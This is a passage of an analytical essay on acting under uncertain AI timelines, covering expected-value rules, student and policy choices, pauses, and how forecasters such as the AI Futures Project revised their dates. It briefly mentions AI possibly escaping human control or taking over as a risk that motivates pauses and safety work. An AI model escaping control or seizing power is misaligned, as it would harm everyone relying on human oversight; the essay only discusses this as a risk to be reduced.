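| Reversible step, perfect test | 1 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 4 |

People who disagree about p may still agree about what to do. With the short wait in the first row, acting now is better only for someone who gives the short timeline more than a two-in-three chance, so a person at 20% and a person at 60% should both wait. Those are roughly the chances Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo gave to AI outdoing any human expert before 2029. With the long wait in the second row, the threshold falls to 40%, so the person at 60% should act now while the person at 20% should still wait.

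The size of d depends on how fast evidence arrives and how fast the chance to act disappears. Economists find the same trade-off in climate policy. The textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes models in which waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast-approaching tipping points favour early action.

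One person can also have two different values of d under the same forecast. If she is considering ending her pension contributions, she loses very little by waiting six months, because she can still spend the money then. If she wants to help make the first Superhuman AI Researcher safe, and it arrives in mid-2027, six months could be most of the time she has. So she could sensibly change jobs because of the forecast and still keep saving for retirement.

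### Tests that make mistakes

Few real tests are perfect. Suppose the test gives the wrong answer 20% of the time in each direction, and waiting still reduces the benefit by a fifth. If the short timeline is true, she acts in 80% of cases and gains 8 each time. If it is false, she acts in 20% of cases and loses 4 each time. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 8 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 4, or 2.8, slightly less than acting now. With these numbers, waiting is better than acting now only if the test is wrong less than about 17% of the time.

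Probably no one has such a good test of the November forecasts. A few more months of benchmark scores would show whether Anthropic's recent pace has lasted, but they could easily mislead people about whether AI is acquiring research taste.

A weak test can still be useful if people can repeat it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom models this in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). In one version of his model, developers have a system that could do the world's work, but they don't know whether the chance of it causing a catastrophe is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. A single test can barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but a very dangerous system will keep failing.

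Bostrom finds that the developers do best if, instead of fixing the delay in advance, they respond to the test results, launching early after repeated passes and late after repeated failures. He adds that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

### Is it safer to be early?

People who take short timelines seriously often argue that acting too early does less harm than acting too late. For example, a student who thinks an essay due on Friday is due on Monday loses a weekend, while one who makes the opposite mistake fails the course.

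This is true of many decisions, but it doesn't follow that acting now is best. In the first row of the table, she loses 4 by being early and 10 by missing the chance altogether, yet she should still wait, because waiting for that test would lose her only a fifth of the 10. The argument also leaves out repetition, since someone who changes her plans after every alarm loses C each time one proves false. And some early actions do more harm than late ones, as following Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have done.

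The argument for acting early is much stronger when the step is easy to undo. Suppose a student takes a leave of absence instead of leaving university for good. The benefit is the same, but C falls from 4 to 1. Acting now is then worth 4.5, which is more than waiting for a perfect test is worth at d = 0.2. Waiting would be better only if it reduced the benefit by less than a tenth.

A small trial can have a similar effect. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company that can adopt AI fully, run a pilot or wait. The pilot costs little, leaves the company free to stop, and lets the company learn how AI works in its own business, which it would not learn by waiting.

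People can easily believe that a step is reversible when it isn't. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites earlier work on what a real option requires: a credible right to take the next step or not, a limited loss, and a meaningful decision later on. For a student taking a leave of absence, this means a written promise that the university will hold her place, enough money to go back, and a date on which she will seriously reconsider her decision to leave. Without that date, she may end up dropping out simply because she never gets round to returning.

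### One student's choice

Suppose a student at the end of 2026 has two years of her degree left and could leave to work on AI safety. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the decisions her work could influence will be over before she would graduate. If so, starting now is worth 10, and if not, leaving for good sets her back 8.

Suppose a student thinks a claim about short timelines has a 30% chance of being true, and that leaving her degree for good would gain her 10 points if it is true and lose her 8 if it is false. Compared with finishing her degree, leaving for good is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 8, or −2.6. If she studies for another year before deciding, she loses half the benefit, so waiting is worth 0.3 × 5, or 1.5, even if the year's evidence settles the question. If she can take a leave of absence, and would then lose only 1.5 by being wrong, that is worth about 2. A leave of absence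 is therefore her best option, although leaving for good would be her worst. She would need to be more than 44% confident in the claim for leaving for good to be better than finishing her degree, and more than about 62% confident for it to be better than waiting a year.

The numbers are invented, and the 10 is the easiest to exaggerate. That figure depends on her having useful work to go to. If she would spend the first year learning things she could have learned at university, B might be 2, and even taking leave would be a mistake.

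Trevor Levin works through a similar choice with specific dates on the blog Multiplier. Someone could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy or go straight into a junior policy job. Levin assumes the degree would make her 40% more effective in each year until 2036. If transformative AI arrived at the end of 2033, she would accomplish the same amount either way, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness.

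Since nobody knows when the most important decisions about AI will be made, Levin spreads them over a range of dates. Using estimates from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, he puts 15% of their total importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Someone who takes a degree would miss the first 15% but increase her effect on the next 45% by two-fifths. That gain is worth 18% of the total, more than the 15% she loses, so on these estimates she should take the degree.

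Levin then counts work before 2029 as three times as valuable as work in the eight years after it. With that multiplier, the degree loses her 45 and gains her 18, so she should take the job. He says the multiplier may be totally wrong, as he adapted it from a survey that had asked a slightly different question. But any multiplier above 1.2 favours the job, so it need not be very accurate. The result also depends on the assumed 40% gain in effectiveness, since a degree that doubled her effectiveness would break even at a multiplier of three. Levin himself is on a four-year leave of absence from a master's and says he probably won't go back.

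### Does work count for more if AI comes soon?

The case for Levin's multiplier is that short-timeline worlds are neglected. If AI arrives in 2027, the few people already working on its risks will have done nearly all the work, but if it arrives in 2040, governments and many more researchers will have joined in.

For example, suppose there is a 25% chance that a short timeline is correct, in which case 1,000 people will have worked on the problem by the time it matters, and a 75% chance that a longer one is correct, in which case 6,000 will have. If the value of one more person's work is inversely proportional to that number, it is six times as high under the short timeline. Work aimed at the short timeline then has twice the expected value, even though that timeline is only a third as likely as the longer one. Levin adds that such work is easier to aim well, because we probably already know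 which companies, methods and political leaders will matter.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that people would not obviously have more leverage if timelines are short. "Leverage" here means the impact a person can expect to have if a given timeline is true, leaving aside how likely it is. Forethought compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. More time lets people build organisations, train researchers and understand the problem better. Forethought also considers how good the future would be if AI did not take over, because preventing a takeover is worth more if what follows is better.

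Its two authors separately estimated this by multiplying the chances of avoiding several other disasters, such as a small group seizing power. One found that the future was worth 29% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, and the other found 54% more. If the two timelines were equally likely, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. The authors have little confidence in these figures, and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 ahead.

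Forethought's conclusions differ less from Levin's than its paper's title suggests. Forethought argues that people who already know the field and can start work at once probably have more leverage on short timelines. Donors probably have more on timelines ending around 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, may have the most on timelines of ten years or more. An experienced safety researcher therefore has good reason to hurry, while someone funding new university departments has less. The argument doesn't apply to someone deciding whether to save for retirement, because her savings don't become more useful when other people neglect theirs.

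### Planning for a wide range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks most people should stop trying to decide whether timelines are short or long. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away.

Ord warns against two reactions to this uncertainty. A minister might pick whichever credible date suits her, like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Or she might wait until the experts agree, which probably won't happen until there is only time for a rushed response. In terms of the rule, Ord thinks d is close to 1 when waiting for certainty. He may be right about that, but people can often make good decisions with much less certainty.

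He also thinks people give up too readily on slow projects. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI roughly a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Ord wrote before the November forecasts. But even someone who now puts the chance at 60% should still write the book if, without AI, it would be more than two and a half times as valuable as the best quick project. (This leaves out any extra weight for short timelines, which Ord accepts can matter more than the risk of being too late.)

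Ord's main advice is that people working on AI risk should divide their efforts, with some preparing for AI in 2028 and others founding research fields that will produce useful results in the 2030s. He would like governments to do more about the possibility that AI arrives early, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone from hedging against early arrival to betting on it.

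Zvi Mowshowitz is more demanding. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback. By the first standard, Ord's book is a bad plan, as are most degrees and new organisations.

The two views fit different cases. Someone writing a book can accept that it may come too late, because other people are preparing for 2027. A government usually can't rely on anyone else to prepare in its place, and a family has only one set of savings, so both need plans that work tolerably well whether advanced AI arrives early or late. Mowshowitz says he hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if a company built it in 2027, so by his own standard the best available plan is to get more time.

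### Slowing AI down on uncertain evidence

The rule is harder to apply to policy, because a government may have to act to make AI companies wait. If it holds off until there is proof of danger, the companies keep building. Slowing them down would delay a step that may be impossible to undo.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies this question with a mathematical model in which people learn about a technology both by expanding it and by letting time pass, and cannot reverse an expansion. Going slowly delays the gains but leaves the option to stop if bad news arrives. The regulator gets the best worst-case result, across all the ways a company might learn, by capping how fast the company may expand and adjusting the cap as the regulator learns.

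Another economist, Gans (2024), argues that if regulators find out about harms mainly by seeing AI in use, delaying its adoption also delays the discovery of those harms. The argument is stronger when regulators could withdraw a harmful system. It is a good reason to allow an ordinary customer service system, but a poor reason to allow one that might escape human control. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend gradual adoption when society can learn about the risks over time.

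Suppose legislators in late 2026 can order an immediate pause, or pass a standby law that lets a regulator order one later if AI shows certain danger signs. Assume the pause has B = 10 and C = 4, while the standby law has B = 6, because the regulator might react too slowly, and C = 0.5. If legislators wait for clear evidence before doing either, and a law takes more than a year to pass, they will probably lose most of the benefit.

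| Chance that the short timeline is true | Pause now | Standby law |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 4.4 | 3.4 |

A legislator who puts the probability at 20% should oppose the pause and support the standby law. One who puts it at 60% should prefer the pause but would still much rather have the standby law than nothing, so the two can agree on the standby law despite disagreeing about timelines. But the standby law also has a downside. Gans cites a study that found patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. If uncertainty about future pauses alone raised C above 1.5, the legislator at 20% should oppose the standby law as well.

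The benefit of a pause depends on what people do with the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a cap. To keep a rival from overtaking it, the company must also reach each level of ability no more than 12 months late. The model covers the period from an Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months at full speed.

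In Gan's scenario, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then returns to its original development path. The company's computing power quadruples every year, so if it starts a year late, it can follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use some of the rest for more safety research. Gan finds that a version of this plan cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

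That looks like a good trade-off, though an 8% chance of losing control of AI is still terrible. But Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If it provides less than 57% of what he assumes, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline. Someone who supports a pause on these grounds is also relying on safety research to work.

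### Is enough already known?

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people spend far too much time on timelines. In her view, it has been clear for years that the risk of an AI catastrophe is too high and too close, and a pause makes sense whether the danger is two years away or ten. She argues that a plan that changes with every new forecast was probably too fragile to begin with. She has seen people abandon projects that might have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones that turned out worse.

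Critics replied that dates affect how to pursue even a robust goal. They determine whether the current American administration will make the key decisions, and so whom campaigners should try to persuade. They also affect how fast donors should spend and whether safety research on today's models will apply to the dangerous ones. Several commenters agreed with her that timelines get too much attention. One added that decisions do depend on whether AI is two, five or 20 years away, but often not on finer differences.

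A more serious objection is that if a pause came too early and nothing visibly dangerous happened during it, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered more. Elmore answers that campaigns gain influence by using it, and that the public needs time to get used to the idea. Both effects seem plausible, and there is little direct evidence about which would be stronger for AI. Her argument supports campaigning now better than it supports stopping all frontier development regardless of the evidence, because campaigning has little downside if AI comes late and stopping development would have a large one.

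### Where the rule breaks down

Because the rule compares averages, following it can mean taking a gamble that no sensible person would take. In Bostrom's simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence arrived safely and cured ageing. If we care only about the average number of years, we should launch it immediately unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%.

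Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. When he accounts for this risk aversion, the best launch date moves later, though often by only a few years, because people keep dying of other causes during the delay. He considers only people who already exist. For anyone who also cares about future generations, extinction would be a much greater loss.

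It is therefore better to exclude any option that carries too high a chance of ruin before using the rule. Dario Amodei did something like this when he declined to order computing power that could have bankrupted Anthropic if growth came a year late. Excluding options works less well when every option might end in ruin. A government that fears both losing control of AI and losing a war to a country that builds it first still has to compare the two risks.

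The rule also gives the wrong answer when the person deciding doesn't bear the whole loss. Suppose B = 10 and C = 4, as before, but a company bears only 1 of the 4 and strangers bear the other 3. The company will calculate that acting now is worth 4.5, just as if the step were reversible. If a perfect test is only a short wait away, it will still act now, even though waiting would be better for society as a whole. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit is meant for companies like this, which gain more from success or lose less from failure than society does.

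Finally, a choice that is right for one person acting alone can be wrong if many people make it. In the earlier example, short-timeline work was twice as valuable because only 1,000 people would have done it in time. If 2,000 more people make that calculation and all aim at the short timeline, extra work on the longer one becomes 50% more valuable than extra work on the short one.

People who act on the same untested claim may also all be wrong at once. A student who takes leave because of METR's report risks a year or two of her own time. If most young safety researchers leave university for the same reason, and the report's estimate is badly wrong, the field could be short of people with advanced training in the 2030s, when Ord thinks it may well need them.

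## Can people who hold short timelines revise them in time?

A student who takes a leave of absence because of a forecast is relying on herself to notice any error in the forecast before the university gives her place away. The forecasters she follows have often changed their dates, in both directions and sometimes within days of new evidence. But many of the decisions people base on those dates have to be made before anyone can know whether the dates were right.

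### Later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project has the best-documented record of revisions, because its members publish their old dates next to their new ones. The table gives Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median dates for AGI, defined here as TED-AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
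| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

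In three months, Lifland moved his forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by about three years, and Kokotajlo moved his by one to two years. The first and last dates in Lifland's column, 2031 and 2027, are for different milestones, so the gap between them doesn't show how far he revised a single forecast.

They gave reasons for most of these changes. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo first moved his forecast away from 2027 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between scoring well on a benchmark and doing the whole job. He suspected that he found the argument convincing partly because progress from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had already slowed. He changed his forecast again that August after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Lifland moved his own forecast to a later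 date in July 2025, after the group corrected its model and a study found that AI had slowed some programmers down.

The reversal in April 2026 came mostly from measurements. Kokotajlo and colleagues switched to a newer version of METR's time horizons and added three new models. They had estimated that the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo lowered that estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. The group also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who had kept predicting early automation, in public and in private.

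In August, Lifland and colleagues added a simpler method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo thought uplift was 2 and would have to reach about 20 for an Automated Coder. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that takes 21 months and gives May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested about 3.5 months per doubling, which would give November 2027, while seven months would give early 2029. A forecaster can, with good reason, change this one input by a couple of months and move the date by half a year or more.

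The question also changed slightly. Until August, only some members had allowed for governments slowing AI down. Lifland and colleagues then agreed to assume that development would go as fast as is technically feasible, so part of the change in their forecasts between April and August may come from no longer allowing for government slowdowns.

METR's report on Anthropic came in November. Even the forecasting group's most aggressive model had given this event less than a 4% chance. That doesn't prove the group was careless, since events given a 4% chance should happen about one time in 25. But in August the group had said it felt somewhat more confident, partly because three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo said the three methods had agreed "independently", although he had guessed the inputs for all of them. The group conceded that it might have subconsciously picked inputs that confirmed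 what it already believed.

The group's caution also moved its forecasts only later. Lifland chose a later date than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes in it. Brendan Halstead, another member, lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%, partly for the same reason. But unknown mistakes can also make a model underestimate the pace of progress, and if METR is right, this model did underestimate it.

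Even so, most of the revisions look reasonable. The forecasters gave reasons for them and stayed within ranges they had already published. In August, Lifland's 80% range for an Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so moving the median forward by a couple of years hardly changed his overall view.

The years before 2025 look worse. Lifland's AGI median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031. Kokotajlo's went from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022 without ever moving later. Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that each one was too small. Lifland had a respectable reason for moving slowly. He discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracts those who expect AI soon. He later wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks.

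### Hassabis and the Metaculus crowd

Demis Hassabis gave a timeline of five to ten years in December 2025 and one of two to three years in October 2026. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said in an interview reported by Tom's Guide. If he meant that he expects this to continue, he should already have given a nearer date, because a forecast should include the effect of any news the forecaster can predict. He may only have been describing the past year. He gives ranges without probabilities, so nobody can check how far his beliefs moved.

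By contrast, Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI seemed to move later by sixteen months. It was April 2027 in August 2025, and in late July 2026 the site's list of questions on AGI showed 23 August 2028.

Much of that change came from the passage of time. In August 2025 the crowd gave a 25% chance that the system would appear before January 2026 and a 50% chance that it would appear before April 2027. If we spread the probability evenly between the published dates, that forecast implied about a 36% chance that the system would appear by late July 2026, and it had not. Rescaling the remaining probability would by itself have moved the median to about July 2029. The crowd's actual median was almost a year earlier, so its members had probably seen things that made them more optimistic about AI progress, though some of the members will also have changed. A headline saying that forecasters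 had pushed AGI back would have been accurate about the date but would have misled readers about why it moved.

### Too fast or too late?

Karthik Tadepalli thinks people changed their views too quickly in November. He wrote an explainer of METR's report in eight hours, largely endorsing it, and within three weeks he disagreed with what he had written. He also calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric" because, he says, alarming news moves them much more than reassuring news does. He mentions posts from people who said METR's results had made them feel physically ill.

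However, good updating involves some asymmetry. Suppose someone gives a SAR in 2027 a 30% chance, and thinks there is a 4% chance that next month will bring news that raises this to 60%. For her current 30% to be right, she must lower her estimate to 28.75% in the other 96% of cases. Over a few years she might make one large increase and two dozen small reductions that she would never think of posting about. Tadepalli's charge is fair against anyone who makes the increases but not the reductions. It doesn't fit the AI Futures Project very well, which moved its dates later during 2025. We can't tell whether it fits most of the people who posted in November, because they had never published a number.

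Zvi Mowshowitz has nearly the opposite complaint. He writes that a large update after METR's report was probably wise, but that it reveals an earlier mistake. He points out that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had already put the figure at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. He is right that part of the news was old. But somebody waiting for outside confirmation could have updated a little in September and a lot in November without making a mistake.

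Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) studied how people respond to evidence in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, using a controlled experiment and data from betting and financial markets. They found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. Someone who follows AI sees weak evidence almost daily, in benchmark charts and product launches, and could easily overreact to each item while being slow to accept strong evidence that should change her mind.

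A revision should also depend on what the evidence is about. METR's report covers the pace of AI research at Anthropic, not the step from a SAR to TED-AI, so a forecaster could easily defend a large update on the pace and a small one on the step. The AI Futures Project revised its estimates of both because its model connects them.

In Tsvi's *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate between Tsvi and the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Demski says his views depend heavily on whom he has talked with most recently. His median estimate for superintelligence is decades away after he talks with Tsvi or Sam Eisenstat, but less than ten years away after he talks with Kokotajlo or Samuel Buteau, even though the state of AI hasn't changed between the conversations. His median has also become shorter on average over several years, so he does respond to evidence, but a person whose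 views shift this way could make a big decision based on whom they had just talked with.

The debate also shows how someone can keep a timeline after giving up an argument for it. Demski had argued that it would be an odd coincidence if AI progress stopped right around the human level. Tsvi replied that it would be no coincidence, because AI models learn mostly from what humans have written. Demski agreed that this defeated his argument as he had put it. He then offered another, that AI companies had twice in about four years found new training methods that raised the limit on what models could learn. People often hold a view for several reasons, so losing one needn't change the conclusion, though it should usually lower the probability they assign to it a little.

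### A test for changes of mind

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a way to judge someone's updates that doesn't require settling who is right about AI. They measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as p(1 − p), where p is the person's probability that the answer is yes. Uncertainty is greatest at 50% and falls to zero when she is sure. They measure movement by squaring each change in p and adding the squares. If she updates correctly, the movement must equal the fall in uncertainty on average.

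When her probability goes from p to q, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). If her present estimate is a good one, she can't expect q to be higher or lower than p, so the difference averages zero.

They illustrate the rule with someone waiting to see whether two coin tosses both come up heads. She starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, she drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to 100% or zero, a total movement of 5/16 either way. The average movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty.

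Now take an invented forecaster who gives AGI by the end of 2030 a 25% chance, then 10%, then 20%, then 60%. Her movement is 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.40², or 0.1925. Her uncertainty has meanwhile gone up, from 0.1875 to 0.24, a rise of 0.0525. She has changed her mind a good deal and ended up less sure than when she began, which is the pattern the test associates with overreacting to news or forgetting what one knew before. (Demski's description of himself sounds like the second.)

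But one path like hers proves very little, because the rule holds only on average. A perfectly rational person will sometimes hear discouraging news just before something extraordinary happens. For someone who starts at 25%, the simplest version of the test gives 95% confidence that something is wrong only if total movement exceeds 3.75. Hers is a twentieth of that. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their more powerful test only on collections of forecasts with total movement of at least 3, which would take about sixteen paths like hers. We also can't tell from a single path that someone is stubborn, because a sceptic who stayed at 3% all through 2026 may have been ignoring the evidence or may have been right to think it weak.

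With enough data, the test can detect excessive revision. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to over 3,000 forecasters who had revised their probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the probabilities moved 20% more than they should have. People who made large revisions on one question tended to do so on others, so this seems to be a lasting trait. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair passed the test once the researchers had removed very rapid fluctuations.

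This test doesn't work on the medians in the AI Futures Project's record, because it needs the probability of a fixed event and a median is a date. Augenblick and Rabin show that even large swings in a person's expected value can be rational if the range of possible outcomes is wide enough, and for AI dates it is very wide. To make their revisions testable, forecasters would have to give the probability of the same milestone by the same deadline, under the same conditions, at every review. The project publishes enough of its distributions to do this from now on.

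### Why quiet years teach so little

Suppose someone thinks that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already. Her median arrival date is always 3.1 years away. She can say "about three years" in 2027, 2028 and 2029 without contradicting herself or ignoring evidence.

An observer who gives equal odds to her view and a rival view, on which AGI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, would learn little from three years of waiting. The chance of three years without AGI is 51% on her view and 91% on the rival view, so the observer's confidence in her view would fall only from 50% to 36%. It would take twelve years without AGI to fall below 10%, and by then a student who left university at 20 would be 32.

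A forecast can be tested much sooner if it concentrates its probability in a short period. Suppose one forecaster gives a SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and her rival gives it 3%. If none arrives that year, an observer who started out 50% confident that the first forecaster was right should drop to 29%. The AI Futures Project has therefore made itself much easier to prove wrong than it was in August, which is to its credit. The evidence might still come late, because a company could have a SAR for months before outsiders heard of it.

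People can also explain away a missed date. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on forecasts he had collected from 284 experts over about two decades. When events went against them, many said that only their timing was off and that what they had predicted would still happen. That is sometimes true, but an AI timeline is a claim about timing, so forecasters who say this concede the whole claim unless they said beforehand how late would be too late. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave an Automated Coder a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030. If none exists by then, he will have been wrong by his own standard. Lifland's equivalent date was October 2070, so for over forty years he could still say that only his timing was off.

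Discussion may not help much either. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Neither side moved far towards the other, and they expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or about one percentage point out of twenty. People who disagree about 2027 have an easier task, because the event they are predicting is much closer than 2100.

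### What to watch in 2027

Benchmark scores are a poor way to separate the two sides. As Epoch AI points out, someone can have long timelines because she expects slow progress on benchmarks, or because she expects fast progress and doesn't think it means much. Another year of record scores wouldn't trouble the second kind of sceptic at all, and perhaps shouldn't. These observations would be more informative:

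- **The length of real tasks.** In October 2026, OpenAI's models succeeded 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes, by Ramez Naam's reckoning. If that length doubles every four months, it will pass two hours by October 2027. If it doubles once a year, it will be about half an hour. Naam says the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, while Greenblatt has put it at only a factor of two or three and not growing quickly. They used different success rates and baselines, but another year of monthly data should show which trend is right.
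- **What researchers would give up to keep their AI.** The median OpenAI researcher would have surrendered 40% of the team's headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. A company with a SAR would rather give up all of its human researchers. If the answer to the same question, with the same older model as the baseline, is still around 50% in late 2027, a SAR is not close.
- **Research taste on problems that are hard to grade.** According to Lifland and colleagues, preliminary results from P-Zero Research put Claude Opus 5 level with "expert humans" at research taste, but on tasks whose results can be verified. Someone who thinks AI is weak at vague problems would expect a clear drop on tasks where the payoff takes months to appear.
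- **Anthropic's pace once it has no one to catch up with.** Its recent progress could be a lasting doubling or partly a one-time recovery. Scores for dated, unreleased models through 2027 would help to distinguish the two, especially alongside figures for how much computing power its researchers use.
- **Skill outside AI research.** If models get much better at AI research during 2027 and hardly better at running a project in a hospital or a law firm, the step from a SAR to TED-AI is longer than the AI Futures Project assumes.

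The last of these matters most for people outside the AI industry, and it seems to have the least data behind it.

A single achievement can also count as a test if people say so beforehand. In his debate with Tsvi, Demski reported that when he asked LLMs to prove new theorems, their proofs usually contained a basic logical error that was hard to spot, and that with newer models the error was just harder to find. Rodriguez reports that AI has since helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years, which should change the views of anyone who was relying on that weakness. It is less clear whether it should change Tsvi's view, because his objection is that AI does badly at truly creative work, and people may have done the creative part.

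### Decisions that fall due first

The next table lists some typical decisions and the evidence that will exist when each becomes hard to reverse. The cases are invented, but the dates are realistic.

| Decision | When it becomes hard to reverse | What people will know by then |
|---|---|---|
| Begin passing a law that takes 18 months and must be in force by mid-2028 | End of 2026 | Nothing from 2027 |
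| Return from a leave of absence that began in January 2027 | Summer 2027 | Whether Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 came true; half a year more of data on pace |
| Order computing power for 2029 | During 2027 | Some of that year's revenue, but not whether growth will last |
| Cut a hospital's training places for 2028 | Early 2028 | Probably whether a SAR arrived in 2027, but little about jobs in medicine |
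| Stop paying into a pension | No single date, but the cost grows every year | All of 2027's results, for the price of one year's contributions |
| Put off having children, for a couple in their late thirties | Two or three years | Probably whether AI outdid human experts before 2029 |

The saver can wait for the tests, the legislator can't, and the student is in between. She will have to answer her university a few months before the end of the year that is supposed to settle the matter. But Redwood Research expects that Anthropic's forecast, at least, will have clearly failed by mid-2027 if it is wrong.

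A forecast can also lengthen and then shorten again while a decision based on it is still in effect. In February 2024 Kokotajlo said he expected to need his money within about three years, because by then he thought AGI would be as likely as not. By January 2026 his median was almost seven years after that remark, and ten months later he expected AI to take over AI research within about a year. Someone who rearranged her savings after each change would have paid to do so twice and ended up roughly where she started.

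### Tripwires, reviews and bets

One remedy is to write down in advance what would change your mind and what you would then do. Anthropic has set such a threshold: making two years' worth of progress in one year. According to Rodriguez, it plans by then to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. The threshold is numerical and outsiders have checked it, which already makes it better than most.

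It has also been hard to tell whether Anthropic has crossed the line, because METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values on both sides of it. A tripwire should therefore specify who measures and what happens when the result is unclear. If the safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm of being late, it makes sense to act as soon as the plausible range reaches the line.

Individuals can do the same on a smaller scale. Lunt published his sceptical predictions after imagining himself gloating over them at Christmas 2027 and realising that it wouldn't count unless they were already public. Some of them will be easy to score, but "Nothing particularly scary happens" won't be, because the two sides will disagree about what counts as scary.

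Regular reviews address a different problem, people's tendency to revise their timelines when they are frightened or have just had a good conversation. Kokotajlo adjusts his dates according to how quickly events are following the scenario in *AI 2027*, which gives him evidence long before the main event it predicts. A review date fixed in advance also forces people to record the small reductions that follow quiet months. Reviews work best when reviewers say exactly what they got wrong, so that readers can see which part of their thinking failed and by how much. Greenblatt did this in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He had expected AI to handle software tasks about 4 times as long as METR's when the results were easy and cheap to check. The actual multiple seemed to be around 20, and he thought well over 100 was plausible.

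Three months between reviews may be too long if AI is progressing as fast as the AI Futures Project now believes. Holding an early review after a specified event, such as a new report from METR, would address this.

Bets make people careful, but bets on AGI are awkward because the winner may have no use for the money. A reader of the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, but conceded that this couldn't work for people who are certain that doom or utopia will follow soon after AGI. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first. Suppose a believer thinks there is a 60% chance that money will be worthless in two years. If she takes $10,000 now and promises to repay a larger sum only if life is still normal, she should accept any repayment up to $25,000. A sceptic who puts the chance at 20% would want at least $12,500, so any repayment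 between those amounts should be acceptable to both.

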